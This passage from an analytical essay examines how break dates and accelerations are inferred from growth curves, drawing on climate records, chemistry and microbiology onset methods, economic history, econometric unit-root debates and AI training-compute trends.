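One can wait for more data or try to reduce the scatter. In *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (March 2026), Foster and Rahmstorf tried to reduce the scatter. The raw temperatures still failed the test with 2024 added. After subtracting the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and solar variation, they found a kink in 2013 or 2014 with over 99% confidence in all five datasets they used. Lenssen, in *How robust is our accelerometer?* (2026), considered the methods generally sound but objected that the tests treat the adjustment as exact. A preprint, *Recent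 Structural Breaks in Global Temperature Series* (2026), faulted the handling of correlated errors, but its own test on the same adjusted data also put a break around 2013–2014.

By October 2026 the raw data had almost reached the threshold. Hausfather ran the search-adjusted test on temperatures to 2025 and got a probability of 0.06 for the average of six datasets, with individual results from 0.02 to 0.13. When he included El Niño, volcanoes and the sun in the same model as the trend, the probability fell below 0.001. This partly answers Lenssen's objection, because with a joint fit the test accounts for uncertainty about the size of these effects, though not for uncertainty about how best to measure El Niño.

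Tandon (2026), in *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study*, quotes Beaulieu as saying that the agreement between datasets is reassuring but that the acceleration may prove temporary. The climate scientist Michael Mann still sees no acceleration over the past ten years. But the evidence now favours a speed-up, partly because the decline in cooling aerosol pollution is a plausible physical cause. The size of the speed-up is less certain. Recent estimates of the current warming rate include 0.27 and 0.35 °C per decade.

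### A break date from a curve that has no break

All these tests compare the joined lines with a single straight line, so rejecting the straight line doesn't establish that there is a kink. Foster and Rahmstorf rejected the straight line when they tested it against a kinked trend and also when they tested it against a steadily curving one, and remarked that the two models "cannot both be right". They estimated current warming at 0.25 to 0.29 °C per decade with the curve, depending on the dataset, and at 0.34 to 0.42 °C with the kinked trend.

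Consider what happens when there is certainly no kink. The curve y = t² steepens at a constant rate, since its slope is 2t and its second derivative is 2 at every date. Fit two joined lines to it between t = 0 and t = 1, with no noise at all. On any interval of length *h*, the best straight line has a slope equal to the sum of the interval's two endpoints, and the squared error, integrated over the interval, is h⁵/180. A split at τ therefore leaves a total error of

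(τ⁵ + (1 − τ)⁵) / 180,

which is smallest at τ = 0.5. The slopes are 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 and 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Each line runs h²/6 below the curve at both ends of its interval, so the two meet at 0.5 without any adjustment, and this is also the best fit for lines that have to join.

The fit shows a threefold acceleration at a date when nothing happened, yet its squared error is one sixteenth of the single line's. With 17 points, the better fit would lower the BIC by roughly 47, far more than the 5.7 penalty for the kink's extra parameters. Scatter of a few per cent would hide the misfit, because the lines are never more than 0.042 away from a curve that rises by 1.

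The error shows up when new data arrive. The table compares the curve with a series that has a real kink at 0.5, where its slope rises from 0.5 to 1.5. All the windows start at 0.

| End of fitting window | t²: fitted break | t²: slopes before and after | Real kink: fitted break | Real kink: slopes before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 and 2.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
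| 2 | 1 | 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 and 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 |

In the first window, the two fits give the same date and the same slopes. In later windows, the break in t² stays in the middle, and each new fit shows that the rate of progress has recently tripled. The size of the increase depends on where the window starts. For a window from t = 1 to t = 2, the best break is at t = 1.5 and the slope ratio is only 1.4.

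Analysts can therefore test a break date by refitting as data arrive and checking whether the date moves. On a curve that bends steadily, each extra year of data moves the estimated break about six months later, and dropping the oldest year moves it another six. The estimated date of a real kink should move only as far as the scatter in the data allows. With the seven-week standard error from the earlier example, a year of new releases would usually be enough to distinguish a kink from a steady bend. Analysts can also run this test without new data by cutting off the existing series at successively earlier dates.

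The warming record shows how to use the check when new data arrive slowly. The best-fitting break since 1970 was in 2012 whether the data ended in 2023 or 2025. Two more years are too few to prove much, because a steadily bending curve would have moved the break by only one year. The break's position is more informative, because steady bending would put it near 1997, halfway through the window and about 15 years before 2012.

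A fitted break date can stay fixed even if the change was gradual. If the growth rate rose gradually over two years and then held steady, the date would settle somewhere inside those two years. The check rules out only a change that is still under way, though that is a common reason break dates are misleading.

Estimates of inflection points also depend on the window. *Developing methods for identifying the inflection point of a convex/concave curve* (Christopoulos, 2014) locates the point geometrically, from chords drawn to the two ends of the data. If the curve has no inflection, one of the paper's methods returns a point close to an edge of the window. For an exponential, that would be the most recent edge, so an inflection dated to the last few months of a series is especially suspect.

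### What makes AI series harder

AI series have few points, which affects everything above. In a series of 17 models, setting aside 15% at each end leaves about a dozen where a break can fall. Two or three unusual models can determine the date, so it is worth refitting with each model left out in turn.

The frontier is also a series of records, so its growth rate can change even when the distribution of model performance doesn't. A hundred random draws from a fixed distribution will contain about five records on average, three of them among the first ten, so a chart of the records rises quickly and then flattens. Conversely, if developers went from five releases a quarter to twenty, the frontier would climb faster for a while even if the typical model got no better. The best of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of twenty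 is 1.87 above it.

Errors in successive records are also correlated. If a model is well above the trend, the next few models may fail to exceed it and so never enter the series, and the next one that does exceed it must also be high. A realistic simulation would therefore generate all the releases, pick out the records, and then search for a break. Simulating scatter around the frontier line leaves out this correlation.

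Models also build on one another, so a lucky advance in one raises those that follow. Treating linked errors as independent amounts to counting the same evidence several times. When Beaulieu and colleagues deliberately made this assumption with HadCRUT, using lines that didn't have to join, they found additional changes around 2000 and 2012 that don't appear in their valid models. In the extreme case, a shock never fades, and the series is a random walk with an upward drift. Such a series can show a convincing bend by chance, without any change in its average pace. Hansen's 2001 review includes tests for telling a random walk from a broken trend, but they would have little power with 17 points.

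Models also finish training some time before the release dates on the horizontal axis. If the delay is constant, a break appears late by that amount, but the slopes are right. If the delay shrinks, the slope is also too steep during that period. Suppose developers cut the delay from eight months to four over a year. The models released that year then represent sixteen months of training progress, so the frontier seems to move a third faster until the delay stops shrinking.

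Finally, the scores change after publication. A single fit produces every ECI score, so a new benchmark result can change the score of a model released years earlier. The shared fit also gives models common errors. If the index overstates the difficulty of a benchmark that only recent models do well on, it will overrate those models together and make the latest stretch look steeper. Anyone who uses the moving-window check on such a series needs to keep the old versions of the scores to tell whether a shift in the break date comes from new models or from revised scores for old ones.

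## What an onset date refers to

Forecasters usually report a break date as the month when progress sped up or a new era began. There are two common ways to construct such an onset date. The first is to fit one line to the slow stretch and another to the fast stretch, extend the first forwards and the second backwards, and take the date where they cross. The second is to draw the tangent at the steepest point of the curve and take the date where it meets the starting level. Both methods rely on data from well before and well after the date, and make little use of data from the bend itself, where the change takes place. Chemists and microbiologists use the tangent method routinely and have had to work out what the result means.

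### Onset temperatures and lag times

In thermogravimetric analysis (TGA), a chemist heats a sample on a sensitive balance and plots its mass against temperature. The curve drops when the substance decomposes. *Thermal Analysis on Pharmaceuticals*, by the instrument maker NETZSCH, gives two standard definitions of where the drop begins. ISO 11358-1 defines an extrapolated onset temperature, where the tangent "at the point of maximum gradient" meets the "starting-mass baseline". ASTM E2550 defines the onset temperature as the point "where a deflection is first observed from the established baseline". In a worked example, the ASTM onset is 219 °C and the ISO onset is 299.1 °C, so the sample had been losing mass for about 80 degrees before it reached its extrapolated onset.

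NETZSCH lists both as characteristic temperatures, along with the temperature of fastest mass loss. The first deflection is closer to a real beginning, but it depends on the smallest loss the balance can detect. Mettler Toledo, another instrument maker, points out that standards and the literature also sometimes define "baseline" differently. ASTM is drafting a common procedure, *New Practice for Determination of Extrapolated Onset*, because its thermal measurement standards only occasionally explain how to find these points.

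Microbiologists have a similar problem with lag time, the delay before bacteria or yeast moved to fresh food multiply at full speed. The most common way to measure it is the tangent method, according to *Assessing methods for estimating microbial lag phase duration* (Opalek, Wloch-Salamon and Smug, 2025). On a plot of the logarithm of population size over time, the method puts the end of the lag where the tangent at the point of fastest growth meets a horizontal line at the starting population. If no cell divides during the lag and all of them then start dividing together at a constant rate, this is when division began. If cells divide slowly at first, it falls somewhere between the first divisions and full-speed growth, and Opalek and colleagues say its interpretation is unclear. Real cultures go through both a phase without division and a phase of slow division, which standard laboratory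 methods often can't separate.

The six methods they compared gave lags of between 1 and 4 hours on one ordinary yeast curve. They also moved cells that were already growing exponentially to a new medium, and the population rose from the first measurement on. Five of the six methods still gave a lag, although growth may have started below its maximum rate. A small starting population adds another error, because growth can begin before the instrument detects any cells. AI benchmarks on which all weak models score near zero can likewise miss early growth.

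### The tangent on a logistic curve

A logistic curve grows from the start, so it has no onset, but the tangent construction finds one anyway. The tangent at the inflection point t₀ has a slope of *kL*/4, so following it down from *L*/2 to zero takes 2/k units of time, and therefore

onset = t₀ − 2/k.

At that date the curve's height is L/(1 + e²), or about 12% of the ceiling. The invented horizon that doubles every six months at first and has a ceiling of 1,000 minutes reaches 119 minutes at the onset, 17 months before t₀. Over the previous three and a half years, it had grown from one minute to 119, doubling almost seven times.

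On a logarithmic axis, the same curve is steepest at its left edge. The tangent there meets the starting level at the first data point, so the onset is wherever the data begin.

*Plasma-Treated Water (PTW) Delaying the Lag Phase of Food-Related Pathogens* applies the tangent to just such a curve, with growth rate *μ* and ceiling *K*. On this curve, cells multiply at nearly their full rate from the first moment, so there is no lag to measure. But if the count starts at N₀, the tangent at *K*/2 reaches the starting level at

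lag = [ln(K/N₀ − 1) − 2 + 4N₀/K] / μ.

A population that starts at a thousandth of its ceiling and doubles every hour at first would have a calculated lag of about seven hours, during which it would grow more than a hundredfold. For a given start and ceiling, the calculated lag is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so a treatment that halved the rate would double the lag even if it didn't delay the first division.

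### When a fast process overtakes a slow one

Suppose that two processes contribute to a total,

y = A e^(at) + B e^(bt),

with *b* greater than *a* and *A* greater than *B*. On a logarithmic axis, the total follows the line ln *A* + *at* while the slow process dominates and approaches the line ln *B* + *bt* once the fast one does. The two lines cross at

t = ln(A/B) / (b − a).

The fast process overtakes the slow one at this date, when the two terms are equal. In the table, the slow process doubles every year. The fast one starts at the beginning of 2020, at 1/256 of the slow one's size, and doubles every four months.

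| Start of year | Slow process | Fast process | Total | Growth rate of total (doublings a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 256 | 1 | 257 | 1.01 |
| 2021 | 512 | 8 | 520 | 1.03 |
| 2022 | 1,024 | 64 | 1,088 | 1.12 |
| 2023 | 2,048 | 512 | 2,560 | 1.4 |
| 2024 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 2.0 |
| 2025 | 8,192 | 32,768 | 40,960 | 2.6 |
| 2026 | 16,384 | 262,144 | 278,528 | 2.9 |

The lines cross at the start of 2024, which gives an onset date four years after the fast process began in 2020. An observer who can detect a 10% excess over the slow process alone would first see a change in May 2022, and one who can detect a 1% excess would see it in September 2020.

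The total alone isn't enough to date the start of the fast process. If that process had begun in 2021 with 8 units, the total for 2020 would be 256 instead of 257, and every figure from 2021 on would be the same. Dating the start requires separate evidence about the fast process, such as when researchers first used a new training method and how well it worked then.

A chart of record scores hides even more of the early stages, because it shows only the larger of the two processes. In this example, the fast process would not appear on the chart until 2024, when it would produce a sharp and real kink even though neither process changed on that date.

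### A jump can put the break before its cause

An onset date can also come too early. Suppose that on a known date *T* the level of a series jumps by *J* and its slope rises by *D*. The later line is then above the extended earlier line by J + D(t − T), which is zero at

t = T − J/D.

If an index rises by 10 points a year, jumps by 4 points on 1 January 2025 and then rises by 18 points a year, the two trend lines, when extended, cross in early July 2024, half a year before the jump. A smaller change in slope makes the crossing earlier. If the index rises by 12 points a year after the jump, the lines cross in January 2023.

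Segmented regression makes a similar mistake, because it forces the lines to join. For evenly spaced data without noise that cover *W* years after the event and at least as long before it, the best joined fit in this example puts the break

J / (D + 2J/W)

years too early. That is four months with two years of later data, and the error grows towards six months as more data arrive. If the slope doesn't change at all, the extended lines are parallel and never cross, but the joined fit still returns a date. With two years of data on each side, it can show an acceleration a year before the jump or, equally well, a slowdown a year after it.

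A break in April 2024 therefore doesn't rule out a cause in September. An analyst who suspects a jump can allow a gap between the lines at the break, but this adds one more quantity to estimate, and random scatter can also produce a gap.

### When modern economic growth began

The world economy grows far faster today than it did in ancient times. *A note on historical economic growth* describes two ways this may have happened. Growth may have accelerated continuously, or a fundamentally new mode of growth may have emerged, in which case another new mode could follow.

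The economist Robin Hanson took the second view in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which fitted a sum of four exponentials to 54 estimates of world product going back to two million BC. In the May 2000 revision, the hunting term doubles every 230,000 years, the farming term every 860 and the industry term every 15. A fourth term, which doubles every 58 years, smooths the transition from farming to industry and is hard to interpret. Farming becomes the largest term in 4700 BC and industry in 1903.

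Hanson expects any new growth mode to exist on a small scale before it affects total growth, so he doesn't treat these as starting dates. Farming populations, for example, had already been growing for several millennia by 4700 BC. His candidate for the industrial mode is science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when world product took about a century to double. He considers the evidence weak, but if he is right, the fast process was under way some 150 years before it overtook the rest of the economy.

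His best argument for separate modes is how well they fit. The average error is 1.8%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, a curve that accelerates until it becomes infinite, in this case in 2004. Fitted only to data up to 1900, the sum of exponentials predicted that world product would grow 35-fold over the next century, and it grew 37-fold. The dates are much less secure. Hanson also tried combining modes as

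(x^p + y^p)^(1/p),

where *p* = 1 gives the ordinary sum and a smaller *p* makes the transition more gradual. This version needs only three modes and fits about equally well, but industry now overtakes the older modes in 2020 instead of 1903. Fitted only to data up to 1900, it puts that date at about 2060, while its estimate of industry's doubling time hardly changes (6.4 years instead of 6.3). Hanson concludes that estimates of timing are less reliable than estimates of growth rates.

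Hanson's equation has no starting dates for its growth modes because an exponential has no beginning. Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that, under this model, every mode was already present in our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. At one doubling every 15 years, the industrial term would have doubled more than 130,000 times since then.

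Roodman's own model has a single process, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy:

growth rate = s · y^0.55,

plus allowances for depreciation and random shocks. Apart from these, each doubling of world product raises the growth rate by 46%, and no date marks the start of anything. His best argument is theoretical. If people reinvest output in technology as well as in labour and capital, growth naturally accelerates, whereas standard models produce steady growth only because economists assume it. He also argues that declaring a complete structural break multiplies entities without necessity.

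Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) plots world product since 10,000 BC against the number of years left until 2047, when the model's median path becomes infinite. Both axes are logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions shrink to "gentle ripples". But output on this chart grows about 46,000-fold, so a doubling takes up only 6% of its height.

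His other check is more informative. He fitted the model to the data before each of fourteen dates and compared its predictions with what followed. World product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, although by then the model had been fitted to some of the faster growth. If the model were right, three results this high in a row would occur among fourteen only about 1% of the time. Roodman takes them as a strong sign that growth in the nineteenth century departed from its earlier pattern.

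Nielsen (2017), in *Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research*, denies that there was any take-off. He uses a simple hyperbola, whose reciprocal is a straight line:

1/y = a₀ + a₁t, with a₁ negative.

A take-off would bend this line downwards. In Angus Maddison's estimates of output for Western Europe and the world, Nielsen finds that the reciprocals stay on a straight line through the Industrial Revolution and bend towards slower growth only from the early 1900s. Economists who saw a take-off used the same data, but they picked out a few points and joined them with straight segments. Nielsen's method can also detect real breaks, such as the shift in Africa's population growth around 1870 to a hyperbola about four times as steep on the reciprocal scale.

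The method's weakness is that reciprocals shrink differences between large values. Nielsen's line for the world gives an output of about 118 billion dollars in AD 1000 and 1,750 billion in 1913. If actual output in 1913 had been 50% above that figure, its point would miss the line by only about 2% of the height of a chart that starts in AD 1000. A substantial acceleration during the nineteenth century could therefore look like a straight line. The same line implies infinite output in 1979, so even on Nielsen's account the process must have changed at some point.

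Nielsen is right that a steep recent stretch on an ordinary chart doesn't establish a take-off. But Roodman's test is better evidence about the nineteenth century, and it counts against Roodman's own smooth model. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examined several data sets, including recent archaeological ones, and found very little support for hyperbolic growth. It accepts that growth sped up over the centuries surrounding the Industrial Revolution, which is a much less precise date than 1820 or 1903.

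## Whether a better fit shows that the process changed

Hanson's best argument for separate modes of economic growth was that they fitted the data more closely than one smooth curve did. People argue the same way about AI when they infer from a break in a fitted trend that something new is driving progress. Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A curve with a break fits the data better than one without.
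2. If the growth process had not changed, the curve without a break would have fitted as well.
3. So the growth process changed.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it contains no date and no cause. Both need further evidence.

It is easier to check whether a bent line fits better than whether the growth process changed, provided that the comparison allows for the extra line and the search over dates. But with AI data, the bent line is usually compared with a single straight line, and fitting better than a straight line doesn't rule out a smooth curve.

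The other premise can't be strictly true, because an unchanged process will sometimes produce a bend by chance. How much this matters depends on how likely a change was beforehand. Suppose a bend as strong as the observed one appears in 5% of series whose process never changed and 50% of series whose process did. If the probability of a change in that period was 10% before seeing the data, the bend raises it to 53%; if it was 50%, the bend raises it to 91%. Independent reasons to expect a change can therefore matter as much as the fit.

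### What can bend a growth curve

Even when a bend isn't due to chance, several different events could have produced it. Suppose an index gains 4 points each time training compute doubles, and compute doubles twice a year, so the index rises by 8 points a year. From the start of 2024, it rises by 16 points a year instead. Any of the following could explain the change.

| What changed | How it doubles the pace | How to recognise it |
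|---|---|---|
| The growth of an input | Compute starts doubling four times a year | Plotted against compute instead of time, the index still gains 4 points per doubling |
| A parameter | Each doubling of compute starts to add 8 points | The plot against compute bends too |
| The law of growth | Developers let models work longer and longer on each problem, which adds another 8 points a year | Models held to the old working time still gain only 8 points a year |
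| The mix of firms | A firm whose models have always gained 16 points a year overtakes one whose models gain 8 | Each firm's own trend is straight |
| The measure | New tests enter the index, and the same improvement earns twice as many points on them | Scores on the old tests alone don't bend |

A changed measure is clearly not a change in the growth process. Faster growth of compute does change the process, because compute helps produce the increase, but it gives no reason to think that methods have improved. The change in the mix of firms is harder to classify, because no firm does anything differently, yet progress at the frontier comes from a faster process than before.

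The checks in the last column need data that outsiders often lack, such as an independent estimate of the compute behind Claude 3 Opus.

### A law that speeds up by itself

Growth can also accelerate when none of these things has changed. Consider the feedback model

dy/dt = c y^(1+p),

where *c* and *p* are positive constants. Dividing by *y* gives a growth rate of c y^p, which rises as *y* rises. Roodman's model of the world economy is of this kind, with *p* = 0.55.

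*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the same equation to model AI systems that help to develop better AI systems. In one version, *y* is the efficiency with which AI turns compute into research work, so research labour equals compute times *y*. Progress rises with labour to the power λ, which is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Good ideas also become harder to find as *y* grows, and an exponent β measures how quickly. If compute stays constant, *p* equals λ − β, so the growth rate rises only if the gain from extra research labour outweighs the growing scarcity of ideas.

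The solution is

y = y₀ (1 − t/T)^(−1/p), with T = 1/(p c y₀^p).

The formula reaches infinity at time *T*. Ord doesn't think anyone working on these models expects growth to actually become infinite, and treats the formula as describing growth until some limit takes over. The table uses *p* = 0.5, a starting value of 1 and *c* = 0.2 per year, which puts *T* at ten years.

| Year | y | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time at that rate (months) |
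|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 42 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.4 | 21 |
| 7.5 | 16 | 0.8 | 10 |
| 8.75 | 64 | 1.6 | 5 |

Suppose an analyst has perfect data for the first seven and a half years and fits two joined lines on a logarithmic axis. The best join is at 4.75 years, where the fitted growth rate nearly doubles, from 0.27 to 0.53 per year. The two lines stay within 10% of a curve that rises sixteenfold, and they fit far better than a single line, even though the growth process did not change at 4.75 years.

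The process can be said to have stayed the same, because the law and its constants were the same throughout, and anyone who knew them at the start could have calculated every later value. It can also be said to have changed, because the work behind the increase was different by the end. If AI systems gradually take over research from people, a laboratory where they do most of it works differently from one where they do almost none, even if one equation covers both. Ord makes a related observation about the logistic curve, whose equation is that of an exponential with a term subtracted. This term is negligible at first but later dominates, so different parts of a fixed law matter at different times.

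Both answers damage the argument from fit. If the process didn't change, the second premise is false, because an unchanged process has produced data that an unbroken line fits badly. If the process did change, it had been changing since year 0, and the break date marks no particular moment in that change.

An analyst could repair the argument by requiring the broken curve to fit better than every plausible unbroken one, but there are many candidates. Ord adds a family that is easy to overlook, starting with dy/dt = y log y, whose solutions grow faster than any exponential but never reach infinity in finite time. With data on seventeen frontier models, an analyst will rarely be able to exclude all the candidates.

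### Perron's known breaks

A break is more convincing if the analyst knew its date beforehand. *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (Perron, 1989) used two famous dates to reinterpret the main US economic series, and economists then spent years arguing over what counts as knowing a date beforehand.

In 1982 Nelson and Plosser had tested fourteen such series and couldn't rule out a unit root in thirteen of them. In a series with a unit root, every surprise shifts the level permanently, as in a random walk, so there is no fixed trend line to return to. Perron argued that most of the series did return to a trend line if one let the line drop with the crash of 1929. *Unit Roots and Structural Breaks* (Byrne and Perman, 2006) reports that he rejected a unit root in ten of the thirteen series, all except consumer prices, interest rates and the velocity of money.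 *Unit Root Tests and Structural Breaks* (Glynn, Perera and Verma, 2007) puts the count at eleven. For quarterly output after the Second World War, Perron let the slope change after the oil shock of 1973.

Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, objected that in practice nobody chooses a break date without having seen the data. He tested nearly every quarter from 1948 to 1987 for a break in US output. If he had used the conventional threshold of 3.1 for the test statistic, he could have reported a significant break in 1950, 1965, 1973, 1980 or 1981. When he allowed for a search over all dates, the threshold rose to 10.2. The highest value in the data was 6.14, for 1950, and a series with an unbroken trend would produce a maximum that high more than 40% of the time. The value for 1973 was only 3.17. Even if economists had considered only dates from 1973 to 1978, they would have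 had a 40 to 60% chance of finding a value at least that high without any break.

Christiano also questioned what it means to know a break date in advance. A researcher may honestly test only 1973, but choose that year on the advice of someone who has seen the whole series. He lists the 1964 tax cut, the oil shock and the financial deregulation of the 1980s as events that could each have changed the trend. AI has far more candidates, since developers release notable models every few weeks. An event supports a break date only if one would have expected it to change the trend without seeing the bend.

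Zivot and Andrews (1990), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, likewise did not treat the break dates 1929 and 1973 as known. They chose the date in each series that gave the strongest evidence against a unit root, and raised the thresholds for rejection to allow for that choice. Perron's ten rejections fell to three: industrial production, nominal gross national product and real gross national product. Byrne and Perman note that the count is six with thresholds designed for very long series. In 1997 Lumsdaine and Papell allowed two breaks in each series and rejected a unit root in five series.

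These counts measure how well Perron's conclusion about unit roots held up, not whether the breaks took place. Perron allowed for a break under both hypotheses, so rejecting a unit root didn't confirm the break. The stricter tests also have faults. Zivot and Andrews calculated their thresholds for series with a unit root and no break, so their test can misclassify a series with both a unit root and a break as one that returns to a broken trend. Christiano conceded that his highest thresholds would probably miss many real breaks.

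But the critics were right about the standard of proof. Kim, Leybourne and Newbold (1999), in *Spurious rejections by Perron tests*, showed that allowing for a break at the wrong date can cause false rejections in a wider range of cases than ignoring breaks altogether. Perron accepted the challenge to his dates and, in *Further evidence on breaking trend functions in macroeconomic variables* (1997), re-examined his earlier findings, treating the break date as unknown.

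### The predictive view

An analyst can avoid these disputes by asking only whether a break improves forecasts, not whether the process changed. The analyst would then keep the break if the model predicts unseen data better with it than without it.

Judging a break by its forecasts has several advantages. A search over old data can't fit the break to observations that don't exist yet, and an unnecessary break tends to make forecasts worse, so the test already penalizes extra parameters. Analysts can also compare any curves by the same standard, without settling whether a feedback law counts as a changing process. Ord's standard for fast-growth models is higher. He would count one as successful if it predicted much better than equally simple alternatives and also explained why growth was so fast.

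However, adding a break can improve a forecast even when the growth process did not change, as in the feedback example. There, extending a single line fitted to the first seven and a half years gives a value of 17 at year 8.75. The two joined lines give 28, which is closer to the true value of 64.

Allowing for a real break can also make forecasts worse. Suppose that an index has long risen by 8 points a year, and that four models have come out at three-month intervals since its slope changed. Their scores vary around the trend with a standard deviation of one point. A new slope estimated from those four models has a standard error of 1.8 points a year. If the true slope has risen to 9, keeping the old one will give better forecasts on average.

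Someone who cares only about forecasts can accept both results. Choosing between two models is harder when they forecast equally well. Christiano fitted two models to US output, and their errors were the same size. After an unexpected 1% rise in output, one model raises the forecasts for the next four quarters by 1.3, 1.4, 1.4 and 1.3%, and then the effect slowly fades to zero. The other raises them by 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.6%, and the effect stays at that level permanently. A few quarters of forecasts would hardly distinguish the two models, despite this long-run difference.

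Acceleration in AI poses the same problem. At year 7.5 in the feedback example, one forecaster assumes that the growth rate will stay at 0.8 per year, and another assumes that the feedback will continue. Their forecasts for three months ahead are 19.5 and 19.8, which few benchmarks are precise enough to distinguish. Their forecasts for two years ahead are 79 and 400.

Even 100 observations are often too few to distinguish a series that returns slowly to its trend from one with a unit root, where shocks have permanent effects. In an example from Stock (1994), *Unit Roots, Structural Breaks and Trends*, the series loses a tenth of each shock per period. At that sample size, the usual test would correctly reject a unit root only 19% of the time, and a test designed to be as powerful as possible would do so 27% of the time.

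Stock was also sceptical of forecasts from broken trends, since a series that has broken once may break again. Treating the break as a one-off therefore understates the uncertainty. Econometricians disagree about how well models with breaks forecast. Byrne and Perman cite Hansen for the view that they forecast badly, and Pesaran and Timmermann for calculations showing that ignoring breaks harms forecasts.

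Forecasts that assume current trends will continue also leave out much of what governments want to know. If faster growth in compute caused a speed-up, a shortage of chips would end it. If better methods caused it, progress might slow much less. A defender of the predictive view can call these conditional predictions, but testing them requires a period of slow compute growth. Policymakers may have to decide before one occurs. Better forecasts are therefore good evidence for a break but can't replace evidence about its cause.

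### Five tests for a break date

Five tests help to separate a change in the growth process from the other explanations for a bend. Each catches errors that others miss.

1. The date should stay put as data arrive. In the feedback example, another fifteen months of data move the fitted break about sixteen months later and raise the apparent speed-up from twofold to 2.7-fold.

2. The break should survive a change of vertical scale. If one plots 1/√y instead of the logarithm of *y*, the feedback curve becomes a straight line, whereas a true kink would remain. Analysts should have a reason for each scale they try, such as a meaningful unit or a growth model.

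3. The model with the break should forecast better. The analyst has to fix the date and slopes before seeing the data used for the comparison, and should include a smoothly accelerating curve among the rivals. The forecasts also need to run far enough ahead for the rivals to disagree.

4. Independent measures should bend at about the same time, allowing for known delays. Byrne and Perman report a result by Bai, Lumsdaine and Stock that the confidence interval for a break date narrows as more series share the break. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon cover many of the same models, so a few unusual releases could bend both. Agreement with training compute or with measurements of real research work would be stronger evidence.

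5. There should be a plausible cause whose date comes from somewhere other than the curve, such as training records or a product release. It should also have consequences beyond the bend itself. If reasoning training caused the speed-up of 2024, for example, models without it should have stayed close to the old trend.

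## Training compute and the start of the deep learning era

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, displaced older methods in much of AI research in the early 2010s. Training compute began to grow much faster around the same time. Historical records document the likely causes independently of the curve, so the change in growth can be well supported even if nobody can date it precisely.

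The claim goes back to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), in which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the training compute of 15 well-known systems. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing 300,000-fold. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles about every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase. Their data started with AlexNet, a neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in September 2012, so 2012 was the start of the period they fitted, not a break they had found in the data.

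The 2018 post divided the history into four eras according to the hardware in use, starting with the years before 2012, when few researchers trained on graphics processors (GPUs). A 2019 addendum by Girish Sastry and others introduced the division into two eras. It added systems going back to 1959, whose training compute had doubled about every two years, and put the change in 2012, where the added data met the original data.

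### A change of slope without a date

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected training compute estimates for 123 milestone systems and plotted 121 of them, from 1952 to 2022. On a logarithmic axis, the slope visibly steepens around 2010. Compute doubled every 17 to 29 months before the change and every 4 to 9 months after it. But Sevilla and colleagues saw no discontinuity, said it was unclear when the new era started, and got almost the same results whichever of two starting years they used.

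| Period | Systems | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009 | 19 | 21.3 | 16.2 to 31.3 |
| 2010–2022 | 98 | 5.6 | 5.0 to 6.2 |
| 1952–2011 | 26 | 19.6 | 15.6 to 25.0 |
| 2012–2022 | 91 | 5.7 | 4.9 to 6.7 |

Sevilla and colleagues chose the dividing year rather than estimating it from the data, and fitted a separate line on each side without requiring the two to meet. With the 2010 division, the later line starts about five times higher than where the earlier one ends. With either division, the lines cross in 2008 or 2009 if extended. That crossing is no more reliable as a break date than 2010 or 2012, because the earlier line is fitted to about one system every three years.

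Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 as the start of the deep learning era for historical reasons. AlexNet was large, ran on GPUs and beat traditional methods by a wide margin, but earlier systems had some or all of these features. Researchers had explained the value of GPUs for large-scale machine learning in 2005 and used them to train image-recognition networks by 2006. By 2010, some networks had nine hidden layers, one more than Sevilla and colleagues count for AlexNet, and neural networks had set records in handwriting recognition and language modelling. Speech researchers came to accept deep learning between 2009 and early 2012, before AlexNet's victory. On this evidence, the changeover took several years, so any single starting date is partly a convention.

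AlexNet needed little compute. OpenAI estimated that its training took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or less than a week on two graphics cards. In Epoch AI's current table, a system published two months earlier used slightly more. If AlexNet changed the compute trend, it did so by giving others a reason to use more compute, and the effect would appear only in later systems.

### What made compute grow faster

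If a laboratory spent the same amount of money on every training run, the compute per run would grow only as fast as hardware improved. Training compute appears to have grown at roughly that rate before 2010. Faster growth requires more chips or longer runs, which usually cost more.

Epoch AI divides the growth in training compute since 2018 into yearly increases of 1.7-fold in the number of chips per run, 1.5-fold in training time and 1.4-fold in the speed of each chip. A 1.4-fold yearly increase means doubling about every two years, so faster chips alone would have kept compute close to its old trend. The rest came from developers using more chips for longer. Consistent with this, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

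This is strong evidence that the growth process changed, since spending was now growing as well as hardware performance. But the measurements begin years after the change, so although they explain why compute has grown quickly since then, they can't show when budgets first began to rise.

The new growth rate has also lasted. Epoch AI found that training compute for notable models released since 2010 grew 4.4-fold a year in data to early 2022. The rate was 4.1-fold in data to May 2024, which had more than three times as many estimates, and a fit to 428 models through September 2025 gives 4.7-fold. If growth had been accelerating strongly, the rate should have risen clearly as new models were added.

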